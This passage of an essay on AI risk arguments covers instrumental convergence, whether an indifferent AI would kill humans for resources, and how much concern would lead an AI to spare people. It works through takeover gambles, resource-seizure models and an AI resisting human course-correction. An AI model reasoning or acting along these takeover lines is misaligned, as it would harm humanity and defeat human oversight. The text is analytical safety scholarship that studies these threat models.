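Sharadin's objection is about what it means for an action to promote a goal, and doesn't involve drawing goals at random. The obvious answer is that the action makes success more likely, but we then have to say more likely than what. One option is to compare every action with doing nothing. But if Artie has applied for a job and will get it only if he does nothing, without even sending a polite email, then doing nothing is clearly the way to get the job. Since it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does, it doesn't promote his goal by this standard.

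After finding problems with other fixed comparisons, Sharadin concludes that we should always compare two particular actions. We should say that seeking extreme resources promotes a goal better than some named alternative, not simply that it promotes the goal.

Extreme resources would very plausibly help with almost any goal if the alternative were to have no resources at all. But that isn't frightening, because a superintelligence would rarely face that choice. The claim would be frightening if extreme resources were also better than moderate ones for almost any goal, but that is false. They make no difference to the gum-buyer, and they would be a disadvantage to someone who wants to be middle-class.

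Sharadin compares this to a man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. This gives us no reason to avoid Brett unless those are his only options. We could ensure that AIs never face the equivalent choice, for instance by guaranteeing each of them a basic income.

This is a good objection to the claim that almost any goal would make an AI dangerous, but it doesn't apply to an AI that wanted as many digits of pi as possible. That AI would spend its basic income on computers and look for more. Sharadin accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence with such an open-ended goal would be frightening. But he points out that Bostrom hasn't shown that goals like this are common. Bostrom would need to show this to make a claim about superintelligences in general, but not about the pi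 calculator.

Sharadin also argues that having an open-ended goal doesn't necessarily make it better to pursue extreme resources than moderate ones, even if it would be better to have them. Trying to get everything is harder than trying to get a moderate amount, and failure could be more devastating.

That is true of the pi calculator too, so what it would do depends on its situation. Suppose it has one secure data centre and values every additional digit equally. It could try to take over the world, with a 1 percent chance of success and certain destruction if it fails. The gamble would be worth it if success meant more than a hundred times as many digits, which it easily could if the machine gained all the matter on Earth. But the machine might do even better to cooperate for now and wait until its chances improved. The difference between having and pursuing resources therefore affects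 when such a machine would become dangerous, and perhaps whether it ever would, but it doesn't make the goal safe.

Sharadin considers another account, on which an action promotes a goal if it brings the world closer to what the agent wants. Acquiring more computers needn't do that, since owning computers isn't the same as having more digits. But by that standard, buying a plane ticket wouldn't promote the goal of visiting your sister either. As he says, supporters of this account usually combine it with one about probability, which brings back the comparison between extreme and moderate resources.

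### When power is the default

Tarsney defends what is left of the convergence thesis, replying to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper on the same theorems, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He measures an agent's power by the range of results it could bring about, including gambles as well as certain outcomes. On this measure, an agent that keeps all its options and gains a new one has more power.

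He also imagines an agent with random goals, but makes fewer assumptions than Gallow. He assumes that no outcome gets special treatment, that any pattern of preferences is possible, and that the agent doesn't value all outcomes equally, but not that the values of different outcomes are independent. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose a path that adds options without removing any. It has no preference between the paths if its favourite plan is available on both, and it chooses the path that gives it more power if its favourite is one of the new options.

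Survival comes close to helping with every possible end. A destroyed agent can do nothing more, while a surviving agent can choose to do nothing or to do many other things. Free information is similar, because an agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney is more hesitant about money and energy, since the claim that they help with every possible end requires a lot of idealization.

This seems to contradict Gallow, who found no general bias towards survival or resources. The two differ mainly in what they count as an outcome. In Gallow's main model, a world in which Sia gains power and then does nothing with it is a different outcome from one in which Sia never sought power, and Sia might strongly prefer either. An agent that gains power in that model therefore always rules out the outcomes in which it didn't. For Tarsney, both paths can lead to the same outcome. He concedes that an agent with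 a strong enough aversion to seeking power might refuse it. A paperclip maximizer has no such aversion, because it cares how many paperclips there are and not how they came about, so Tarsney's version fits it better.

Real choices usually involve giving something up, and then it may not be clear which path offers more power. Tarsney proves this with a pair of options that we can illustrate with four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, with the rest at a sixth each. An easy-to-please agent is perfectly happy with three of the outcomes and hates the fourth. A hard-to-please agent is happy with only one. Their chances of ending up happy are:

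| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants to be able to prevent the one disaster, while the hard-to-please agent wants to be able to make its favourite outcome more likely. We can't predict the choice unless we know something about which kind of agent is making it. No general ranking of situations by power can solve this problem, so a person who claims to know nothing about an AI's goals often can't say what it would do.

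Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent that has a good chance of absolute power (the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty). No agent that maximizes expected utility would prefer any other situation, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Many such agents would make large sacrifices or take large risks to get it if they otherwise had little control over what happened. But if future AIs live among many rivals, as people do now, seeking power will usually be dangerous and will rule out some good alternatives, such as a quiet life. Convergence may then be of relatively little use for predicting how they will behave.

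This is the best support so far for a version of the argument that doesn't name a goal, but it depends on how powerful the AI could become. It also has an exception for agents that expect to do very well without taking over. For example, the gum-buyer with a dollar and a shop across the road has almost nothing to gain from ruling the world, and would refuse if it had to give up much to do so.

An agent can gain absolute power in this sense without taking power away from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them suggested different toppings, the others would defer. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney suspects that power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but he leaves the details to future work. The pi calculator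 and humanity would be in that position if they both needed the same land and energy.

Tarsney says that a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about, but he doesn't claim that the chance is that high. He also hasn't argued that the goals of real AIs will be anything like random, and he allows that those goals may make AIs reluctant to seek power, or make any power they gain harmless. Thorstad's 2026 paper doesn't discuss these results, but his example of the old lady applies to them too. A random draw can represent our ignorance about an AI's goals without describing the training that will produce them.

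## Is indifference enough, or must the AI be hostile?

An AI wouldn't have to hate people to kill them. It would do so if it gained something by killing them, or by taking what they need to live, and had no reason not to. But some indifferent AIs would gain nothing from either, so indifference alone isn't enough.

The best-known statement of the idea that indifference is enough comes from Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but your body contains atoms that it could put to another use. Yudkowsky (2006), a draft of the chapter, already included the sentence. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an earlier work by Yudkowsky, also lists "uncaring" and "hostile" separately among the ways an AI might turn out.

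People who quote the sentence usually leave out the passage just before it, where Yudkowsky describes an AI with molecular nanotechnology that could rearrange all the matter in the solar system unopposed. This would kill us unless the AI took the effect on living things into account when choosing its changes. So the argument assumes an AI that is extremely powerful as well as indifferent.

The idea that indifference is enough is now standard among people who expect a catastrophe. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of debates about AI risk, found 12 speakers who argued that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity. In the study's summary of their reasoning, which does not involve hatred, the AI seeks resources for goals that have no place for humans, and then competes with us or displaces us.

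### Atoms, sunlight and rivals

Nate Soares gave a fuller version of the argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), which assumes an AI that is completely indifferent to humans and all other sentient life. The AI could burn the biosphere as fuel. If it built collectors around the sun instead, the Earth would freeze and we would die, even if the AI did nothing to us directly.

A common reply is that the AI might as well leave us alone, because the rest of the universe contains far more energy than the Earth does. Soares answers that the AI can mine the asteroids and burn the forests too, as long as it gets more energy from the forests than it spends harvesting them.

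*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) estimates how much energy an AI could get from sunlight and from living things. An average square metre of land receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10^8 joules in living things. Burning all the living things on it would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. This is a small, one-time gain, but the AI could then cover the cleared ground with solar panels.

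Soares also argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first even if people weren't. The first AI could watch everyone closely enough to prevent this, but Soares thinks killing us would be easier.

In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano objected that these gains are tiny. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. He thought it more plausible that very rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate and make the Earth uninhabitable. Even then, keeping the planet livable might delay the AI by only about a month. Christiano still considered an AI takeover reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but mainly for other reasons, such as a war between AIs in which a few days' delay could decide who wins.

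### Side effects and deliberate killing

If an AI's factories overheated the planet, our deaths would be a side effect, because the factories would work just as well if we had all moved to cooled shelters. Our deaths would be part of the AI's plan if it killed us to stop us from building a rival.

Writers often conflate indifference and hostility. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an AI that concludes we are in its way and need to be eliminated, then compares our extinction to the deaths of insects on freeways. The comparison better fits an AI that overheats the planet as a side effect, because drivers kill insects unintentionally, without first deciding to eliminate them.

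The two kinds of harm can also occur together. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives an example in which an AI pursues rapid economic growth, which leads to severe climate change. People realize the danger and try to change course, but the AI resists. The AI causes the warming as a side effect but resists deliberately. The paper points out that none of this requires an openly hostile AI.

If human deaths were only a side effect of what the AI was doing, a family in a well-stocked bunker might survive, because the AI wouldn't be looking for them. An AI trying to eliminate everyone who could build a rival would search the bunkers, and to the family this would look exactly like hatred.

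One way to tell an indifferent AI from a hostile one is to ask what it would do if it had an easier way to get the same result without hurting anyone. Suppose people could permanently give up the ability to build advanced computers, and the AI could easily confirm this. An indifferent AI that only wanted to prevent rivals would have one less reason to kill us, but a hostile AI would still want to because hurting us was its goal.

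### A model with no weight on humans

Suppose that an AI values only resources, and that leaving humans alive would cost it a fraction c of what it could otherwise have. Count everything it could have as 1. Its options are then worth:

- remove the humans: 1
- leave them alive: 1 − c + w

Here w is the weight it gives to human survival, measured in the same units. A strictly indifferent agent has w = 0, so it removes us whenever c is greater than zero. (With a positive w, it would spare us if w were greater than c.)

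The size of c makes no difference to a completely indifferent agent. At Christiano's lowest figure, one part in a trillion, such an AI that could make a trillion paperclips would kill everyone to gain one paperclip. Christiano's estimate is therefore a poor objection to Soares's argument about complete indifference, but it is a good reason to ask whether a real AI would be completely indifferent. Soares agreed in the comments that his post doesn't show we will probably all die, and that showing this also requires an argument that AI is unlikely to care about us at all.

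What matters is whether c is positive, which is less obvious than it looks. Removing people has costs, and living people can be useful, so c is a net figure:

c = g − k − t

where g is what the AI would gain from our land, energy and matter, and from no longer having to guard against us; k is the cost of killing us, including the risk of failure; and t is the value of anything we would do for it if we lived. Suppose that g is 5 and k is 1. If t is 3, then c is 1 and the AI removes us. If t is 6, then c is −2, and the same AI keeps us alive without caring about us any more than before.

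The conclusion that an indifferent AI would kill us therefore depends on several assumptions:

- The AI has a goal that more resources always serve.
- It is powerful enough to remove us cheaply.
- It wouldn't gain more from trading or cooperating with us.
- Nothing in its goals or design limits what it may do to get resources.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a more general result about an agent whose utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the states of different regions of the universe. The agent is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally, but it can still move resources from that region to others. Suppose actions in that region would return at least as many resources as they use, and the resources they return would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region.

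They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy any bit to get a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. Suppose that humans live in a region that reads 101, and that the agent cares only about another region, which reads 000. If it leaves the humans alone, it has to destroy one of its own bits to flip another, and ends up with a single 1. If it destroys all three human bits, it gets enough energy to change 000 to 111, so it does better by destroying the humans' region even though it is indifferent to what happens there.

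Both researchers worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose announcement, *New paper* (2015), includes the important condition that the agent must gain more from the resources than it uses to extract them. The proof also assumes an ideal agent that always finds the best strategy, and the paper barely covers other agents that might fight back. The proof shows what the ideal agent would do if it could, but leaves open whether a real AI would work out how to do it.

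### Would it rather trade?

Grace (2023) disputes the argument that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. A million ants could live on about three dollars' worth of sugar a day. For five dollars, they could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria, and they would be even more useful inside pipes. Grace concludes that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want, whereas an AI could talk to us.

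This is a good point about ants, but Grace finds it less reassuring because ants can do things we can't, while AIs may eventually be able to do everything we can. Soares, whose post was partly a reply to Grace's, says that an AI will stop trading with you once it can rearrange your atoms into a better trading partner. He compares us to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car was invented. Most of the remaining horses are there because some people like them.

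The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, defines a misaligned AI as one that gives human welfare zero weight, so the argument is about indifference in the strict sense. In one version of the model, a paperclip maximizer needs zinc, humans produce it, and nobody can stop the AI from stealing it. The AI can take everything now, after which people will produce much less, or it can take a smaller share every year, like a tax. It taxes us if

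δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where S is what it gets by taking everything in the first year, s is what it gets in each later year if it does that, T is the yearly tax, and δ is how much it values next year compared with this year. If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 1, the AI prefers taxes as long as next year matters at least 44 percent as much as this year. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

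The weak point is s, because the model doesn't let the AI replace people with machines. If the AI could remove us and get 8 units of zinc a year from robots on the same land, then s would be 8, more than it could collect in taxes, and it would gain by removing us however patient it was. Thompson replies that the AI might have better uses for its computing power than making zinc, and so would leave the zinc to us. But people also use land, food and energy, and an indifferent AI would compare our output with what it could produce from those resources without us.

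Even if Thompson is right, people might survive but lose their freedom. He calls the taxing AI a "rational autocrat" and adds that it might be a rational slave owner. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) count humanity as destroyed if people permanently lose the ability to make meaningful choices and control their own destiny. On that definition, an indifferent AI that found us useful could destroy humanity without killing anyone.

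### Harmless indifferent goals

Other indifferent agents, such as the gum-buyer, would leave us alone because their goals don't require much. The goals below also give human welfare no weight, but each could become dangerous with a small change.

| Indifferent goal | Why it may be harmless | What could make it dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Print one page | one printer is enough | wanting to be ever more certain that the page came out |
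| Win the chess game now on the board | the game will end before any investment pays off | already having enough power to threaten the opponent |
| Keep one greenhouse at 20°C with its own heater | the goal rules out other equipment | dropping the words "with its own heater" |

Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for accepting any result that is good enough, as opposed to maximizing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that satisficing would make an AI safe, even if its task were small, because an easy way to get a good enough result might be to build another powerful agent to do the job. That second agent might not stop when the result is good enough.

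An AI that cares only about the near future has lost most of the reason to seize power. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of someone who mainly wants to win a timed game of chess, and who shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to get better at chess. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AIs that do.

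Thompson warns that short horizons could backfire. In the zinc example, an AI that valued next year only 30 percent as much as this year would take everything at once. This is consistent with Grace. An impatient AI has less reason to spend years gaining power, but if it already has power, it has less reason to keep us alive and productive. A short horizon is therefore more useful for preventing a takeover than for protecting us after one.

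A goal confined to one place may be the least safe of the three, because the means of achieving it needn't be confined there. In the toy universe, the agent cared about only one region and still burned the other. Arbital's *Instrumental Convergence* page mentions a superintelligence that wants only to keep a single button pressed. Keeping it pressed takes very little energy, but the AI could always protect the button a little better from earthquakes, asteroids and people. The greenhouse is harmless only because its goal also limits the equipment it can use.

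An AI could have such limits without being kind. It might refuse to take anyone's property only because it has a final goal of obeying property law. It would give human welfare no weight, and would let us starve if the law allowed it, but it wouldn't grind us up for atoms that belonged to us. This doesn't show that engineers could reliably give an AI such a limit.

### Agents that don't maximize

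Grace also questions whether capable AIs would be maximizers. Maximizing a utility function perfectly would take an impossible amount of computation, so real agents only approximate it. Grace calls systems that push towards a goal without being true maximizers "pseudo-agents" and points out that people are pseudo-agents too.

At the weak end, Grace imagines a housekeeping robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It reliably tidies the house but never looks for strange new ways to keep it tidy, such as getting rid of the people who live there. It also has no tendency to turn itself into a maximizer, unless some of its reflexes happen to have that effect.

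This robot isn't a very strong counterexample, because it can hardly plan. If high capability means skill at planning, the argument doesn't apply to it. Grace's other example is more of a challenge. An AI that works to make Walmart profitable could forecast sales and make long-term strategic plans, yet never consider using nanotechnology to manipulate customers' brains, because its makers designed it to follow a different pattern of behaviour. It would be a capable planner and might give human welfare no weight, but it still wouldn't take every opportunity to increase profits.

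Grace expects some demand for AIs like this. Employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. And if maximizers tend to cause disasters, they will probably cause smaller problems first, which would give customers a reason to avoid them. But an AI that finds better ways to achieve a goal is more useful, and Grace agrees that there are also incentives to build AIs like that. Grace also says that humans may be quite far from true maximizers but are close enough to be alarming. So an indifferent AI could be dangerous without being a perfect maximizer, but nobody knows how close to one it would have to be.

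*AI Survival Stories* argues that AIs would seek power even at humanity's expense. In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc objects, much as Thorstad does, that a father needs some power to look after his children, but more power isn't always better for him.

Svarc also compares AIs to countries. Countries have long-term goals, favour some people over others and often come into conflict, but we wouldn't conclude from this alone that they will destroy humanity. We would want to know how they might do it, for instance through nuclear war. Soares's argument does describe how an indifferent AI might destroy us, but it works only for an AI that keeps gaining from more resources, which the father in Svarc's other comparison does not.

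### Must someone make it nasty on purpose?

In 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib to a list of claims by Yudkowsky. He agreed that AIs aren't "automatically nice" and that a paperclip maximizer could hurt people without hating them, since leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips. But he didn't think AI would suddenly become far more capable than people. He also called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, because no creature is automatically nice, and certainly not humanity.

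Caplan wanted a stronger premise, that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice." He found this plausible, but only because he expected many governments to build un-nice AIs on purpose. He was no more afraid of these AIs than of the un-nice governments that already exist.

He is right that "not automatically nice", like E-possible, can't support a prediction. But he accepts that a paperclip maximizer would hurt us without hating us, so it is odd that he expects dangerous AIs only from governments that want them. A reader called John noticed this and commented that the paperclip point seems to imply that people could easily make a dangerous AI by accident. Another reader added that every large computer program in history has had bugs.

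Yudkowsky asked Caplan which of three things he believed: that a paperclip maximizer wouldn't be dangerous even if it were smarter than us, that it would never become much smarter, or that nobody would build one except on purpose. Caplan's post best fits the second, since he had rejected sudden large gains in capability. His position is consistent, because an indifferent machine with roughly human abilities would have to obey the law and earn its resources, much like an indifferent company. So they disagree mostly about how powerful the AI would become, and little about whether it would be hostile.

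The comparison with humans also supports Caplan's argument less than he thinks. Another commenter pointed out that people tend to be nice within their own groups because they depend on one another. If a superintelligence didn't depend on us, it would have no such reason to be nice.

Other readers debated whether an AI that didn't need us would simply ignore us. One quoted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expects very intelligent AIs to be interested mainly in each other and notes that we don't exterminate ants, except the few that invade our homes. A reader replied that ants do useful work for the environment and can't threaten us as we might threaten an AI. The exception for ants in our homes is also worrying, because if an AI wanted to use the whole Earth, we would all be in its way, as those ants are in ours.

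### What hostility would add

Indifferent goals can conflict with ours even when both could be achieved together. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes. But if there isn't enough energy to change everything, each has a reason to take energy from the other, even though neither objects to what the other wants.

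A hostile goal is aimed at people, which makes it more specific than an indifferent one. The goal of making humans suffer must include some concept of humans and of suffering, just as a friendly goal must include some concept of humans and their welfare. The goal of making paperclips requires none of these concepts, although an AI pursuing it would need to understand people to outwit them.

It would therefore be strange to get a hostile goal by accident while trying to build a paperclip machine. But a specific goal isn't unlikely if people are aiming close to it. Engineers who had almost succeeded in making an AI care about human welfare would already have given it the right concepts, and a single wrong plus or minus sign might then make it hostile. A government could also deliberately build an AI that wanted to hurt its enemies. Christiano included AIs that "may just not like humans very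 much" among the possibilities he considered more likely than death from complete indifference.

The two kinds of agent also behave differently when killing people is expensive.

| What the AI wants | If killing us would increase its resources | If killing us would reduce its resources |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | kills us | leaves us alone or puts us to work |
| Human extinction | kills us | kills us anyway |
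| Human suffering | might keep us alive to hurt us | might keep us alive to hurt us |

The first row assumes a maximizer that can kill us without risk to itself. Trade, rivals and the threat of punishment could all protect us from an indifferent maximizer, because they change what it gains from killing us. They would protect us much less from an AI that wanted us extinct, because it would accept some losses to achieve that.

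The last row is the most frightening because an AI that wanted us to suffer might prevent us from dying, which could be worse than extinction. An indifferent AI would have no such reason to keep people alive in misery. It might enslave us if we were useful, and that could also be terrible, but Thompson notes that a patient slave owner is worse off using torture if it makes people produce less. A hostile AI would accept the lost production to make us suffer.

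An argument for extinction therefore doesn't need hostility, though an argument for deliberate, lasting torment probably does. Without hostility, the argument for extinction needs an AI that has a positive c and is able and willing to act on it. E-actual doesn't guarantee such an AI, because the greenhouse controller would be enough to make E-actual true. A sufficient premise would be that somebody will build an indifferent agent that keeps gaining from more resources, has the power to take ours, gets more by taking them than by leaving us alive, and has no limit that stops it.

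## How little concern for humans would lead an AI to spare them?

An extremely powerful AI might spare us if it gave our survival as little as a billionth of its concern. A weaker AI, or one competing with rivals, would have to care far more. Either could keep us alive without ever letting us govern ourselves again.

In the model of an AI that values only resources, w is the value it places on human survival, and c is the share of all resources it gives up by leaving us alive. If we raise w slightly above zero, the AI spares us when c is smaller than w.

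### How small is small?

In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that c, the share of all resources an AI would give up by sparing us, is between a trillionth and a billionth. An AI that values our survival as much as one ten-billionth of all resources would spare us if c is a trillionth, because it values our survival a hundred times more than the resources it would give up. If c is a billionth, it values our survival only a tenth as much as those resources, so it would kill us.

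Christiano puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, so a billionth would be about $100,000. He notes that human societies would spend much more than a trillionth on things like preserving the environment or respecting gods that hardly anyone believes in.

An AI that spared humans would lose resources mostly through delay. The universe is expanding, so an AI that starts later will reach slightly fewer galaxies before they move out of range. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's industrial growth by less than a month, which would lose it well under a billionth of its long-run resources. Leaving the Earth habitable would take the most resources. Boiling the oceans and keeping people in shelters would take fewer, and scanning their brains and running them as computer programs would take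 fewer still, which might be about a trillionth. So an AI could care enough about humans to preserve them in some form, but not enough to leave the Earth habitable.

### When sparing people is expensive

Christiano's figures are for an AI that has already won. Suppose a weaker AI has a 90 percent chance of keeping power if it leaves people alone and a 95 percent chance if it kills them. Then c is 0.05, which is 50 million times Christiano's higher figure. An AI that valued human survival at 1 percent of everything would still kill us, even though that is a lot of concern by the standards of this debate.

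In a war between AIs, the few days' delay that Christiano worries about has the same effect. If the delay lowered one AI's chance of winning by ten percentage points, c would be 0.1 for that AI.

An impatient AI also loses more from delay. If it discounts the future by 5 percent a year, roughly as a human investor might, it loses about 0.4 percent of the total value by delaying everything for a month, which is four million times one billionth of that total.

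Killing people can also hurt an AI's own plans. Redwood Research notes that an AI might want to keep human allies during a takeover, which would lower c and could even make it negative. But an AI with w greater than c might still neglect us. People and organizations are bad at acting on very small priorities, even ones that take few resources, because each takes some attention. Redwood Research thinks it possible but unlikely that an AI would slightly want to keep us alive and never get around to it.

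### Would an AI care even that much?

Because sparing humans would take so little of a powerful AI's resources, Christiano thought the argument should be about whether AIs will care about us slightly, rather than how much energy there is in a forest. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, rather than 99 percent. He argued that minds tend to have messy preferences and that there are many ways to care a little about the civilization that created you. He knew of no convincing model of AI psychology that made complete indifference nearly certain.

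An AI could also slightly prefer that we didn't exist. In that case w would be negative, and the AI would kill us even if it gained nothing else by doing so. Christiano's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that an AI would be exactly indifferent to us, but only partly a reason to expect it to spare us.

He also gave a stranger reason an AI might spare humans. A civilization that survived its own AIs might simulate other AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation might spare people for the reward. In the model, this possible reward lowers c without changing w, so it could lead even an AI that didn't care about us at all to spare us.

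Soares answered that his post was only about complete indifference. He considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But if such an AI replaced us with an improved imitation of humanity, he would count that as killing us. He also thought that making an AI care about us even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as solving all of alignment.

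They resumed the argument under a later post in which Soares argued that a broad concern for other beings is part of what humans happen to value, and that other minds needn't share it. Christiano found that claim easier to defend than the claim that AIs will have no kindness at all. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have observed, and he thinks we would spend more than a millionth of our resources on helping weaker creatures get what they want. Anyone confident that AIs will spend less than a trillionth is predicting that they will be a million times less kind than we are. AIs also learn by imitating people, in settings that reward them for seeming kind.

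One example is weak evidence, but the other side has none. Another commenter objected that people devote far more to eating animals than to protecting them. Christiano had already discussed cows. He thinks we kill them because it helps us achieve other goals, not for arbitrarily small gains. In the model, people give cows some weight, but c is large because people like beef. If that's right, the example is reassuring only about AIs that have little to gain from killing us.

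Soares's main reply was that "caring about what weaker creatures want" could mean many things. He asked whether an AI that cared about a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. If humans met a young alien civilization, he guessed, we would teach the aliens about friendship instead of giving them what they wanted. Christiano answered that if the aliens hated our help, most people would try something else, and that it isn't so hard to care about someone without doing things they consider as bad as murder. By the end, Soares had moved somewhat towards thinking that an uncaring AI might keep people and warp them to suit its own tastes instead of killing them.

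Redwood Research sides more with Christiano. It roughly guesses that an AI that took over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive about 85 percent of the time, and that about 25 percent of takeovers would lead to literal extinction. A reader who accepted the same general reasoning put the chance of even a little care at no more than 10 to 15 percent. No experiment supports either estimate of AI motivation, and they differ mostly because of a disagreement about w.

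### A gap in the shell

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues against people who expect an AI to leave us alone simply because the solar system is so large. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce its energy by about 4.5 ten-billionths, the fraction of the sky that Earth takes up as seen from the Sun. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and we can't expect him to give us $77 just because he is rich.

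This is a good reply to anyone who grants that the AI doesn't care about us, but Christiano doesn't grant that. Yudkowsky agrees that Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie "if he wanted to", and stresses that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

Yudkowsky also notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. An AI could keep our bodies running on roughly two quadrillionths of the Sun's output, about 200,000 times less than it would give up by leaving the gap. This figure covers only the energy our bodies use, not a planet to live on.

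He also makes a point that applies more directly to Christiano's argument. If Arnault spent $77 on each of a series of randomly chosen things, he would run out of money before buying three billion of them, and there are many more possible things than that. So it isn't enough for an AI to care slightly about many different things. Christiano would say that humanity isn't a random item on the list, since we built the AI and it learned from us. That does make an AI's preferences more likely to have something to do with humans, but it's less clear that we would like those preferences.

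### Caring in the wrong way

The threshold calculation treats concern as a single quantity, as if every AI with a positive w wanted the same thing for us. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, disputes this. An AI that has picked up some human-like values might have only a few of ours, or distorted versions of them, rather than all of them at a low weight. It might then satisfy the values it has in ways people would hate.

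Suppose an AI spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". The supplement lists several things this might mean in practice:

- The AI grants every wish without safeguards, until someone wishes for humanity to end.
- It holds people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts all animals nearly equally as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous ones.
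- It runs digital copies of everyone on a clump of computers, where the first people to master the system become dictators forever.

The supplement offers these as illustrations, not predictions. It argues more generally that an AI's preferences would affect one another. People who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change us too.

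So w should count only the value an AI places on our surviving in a form we would accept. An AI could devote a thousandth of its resources to human-like beings and still have a w of zero, because it would rather have its own improved version of us.

But the list makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it doesn't show how likely the bad interpretations are. An AI that understood people well enough to outwit them would also know that they didn't want to live in a nematode paradise. Christiano suggests that an AI could leave us alone if it wasn't sure how to help. That seems reasonable for an AI that cares what we think, but it wouldn't protect us from one that cares only about some feature of humans, such as how often they smile.

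Several of the listed outcomes also leave people alive, at least for a while, so they are better reasons to doubt a good future than to expect extinction. The number of deaths also depends on what counts as death. Redwood Research includes cases where an AI changes people's minds, without their consent, into something they would consider as bad as dying. Soares would presumably agree, so part of the disagreement about how many people would die is about the definition.

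### Competition between AIs

Competition could also reduce the influence of AIs that care a little about humans. Suppose half of all AIs spare resources for people, and this makes them grow 1 percent more slowly in each generation than the rest. After 500 generations, they would control less than 1 percent of all resources.

If kindness put AIs at a disadvantage of only a billionth per generation, though, nothing noticeable would happen in 500 generations. The kind AIs would take about a billion generations to fall to roughly a quarter of the total. Christiano therefore thinks there is almost no selection against very small amounts of kindness. Competition is a serious threat only when kindness is a large disadvantage, as it might be early on, while AIs are fighting over the Earth itself and people are using land that one of them needs. Redwood Research likewise says slight concern wouldn't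 be enough in some situations, including an industrial race that AIs can't agree to stop.

AIs might avoid this by making binding agreements with one another, or one of them might get so far ahead that it had no competitors. A patient AI could also expand as fast as its ruthless rivals and help people once its position was secure, but people might not survive until then.

### Concern that something else outweighs

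Most misaligned AIs would not be indifferent to humans. As Thorstad points out, an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to take over the world. A prediction of catastrophe requires much worse misalignment than that. Thorstad suggests two ways of saying how much worse, and both allow the AI to care about people.

In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI considers some kinds of human disempowerment significantly less bad than it should. In "rapid swamping", it cares so much about other goals that feasible progress on them would outweigh the badness of disempowering humans.

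Suppose the proper disvalue of disempowering humanity is 100 and an AI assigns it only 10. The AI underweights our freedom, but if the most it could gain by taking over is 5, it has no reason to do so. A second AI assigns the full 100 but could gain 500 by using our power stations to calculate pi. It gives our freedom its proper weight but still has reason to take over, because the gain is larger. The threshold for sparing humans therefore depends on how the disvalue an AI assigns to disempowering us compares with what it could gain, rather than with the proper disvalue.

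The word "feasible" also means that an AI's values could become dangerous without changing. If the first AI later became powerful enough to gain 50 by taking over, its 10 units of concern would no longer protect us. This is consistent with the earlier result that more powerful AIs need less concern to spare us, because that result measured concern as the share of its resources an AI is willing to use on us, while here it is a fixed amount.

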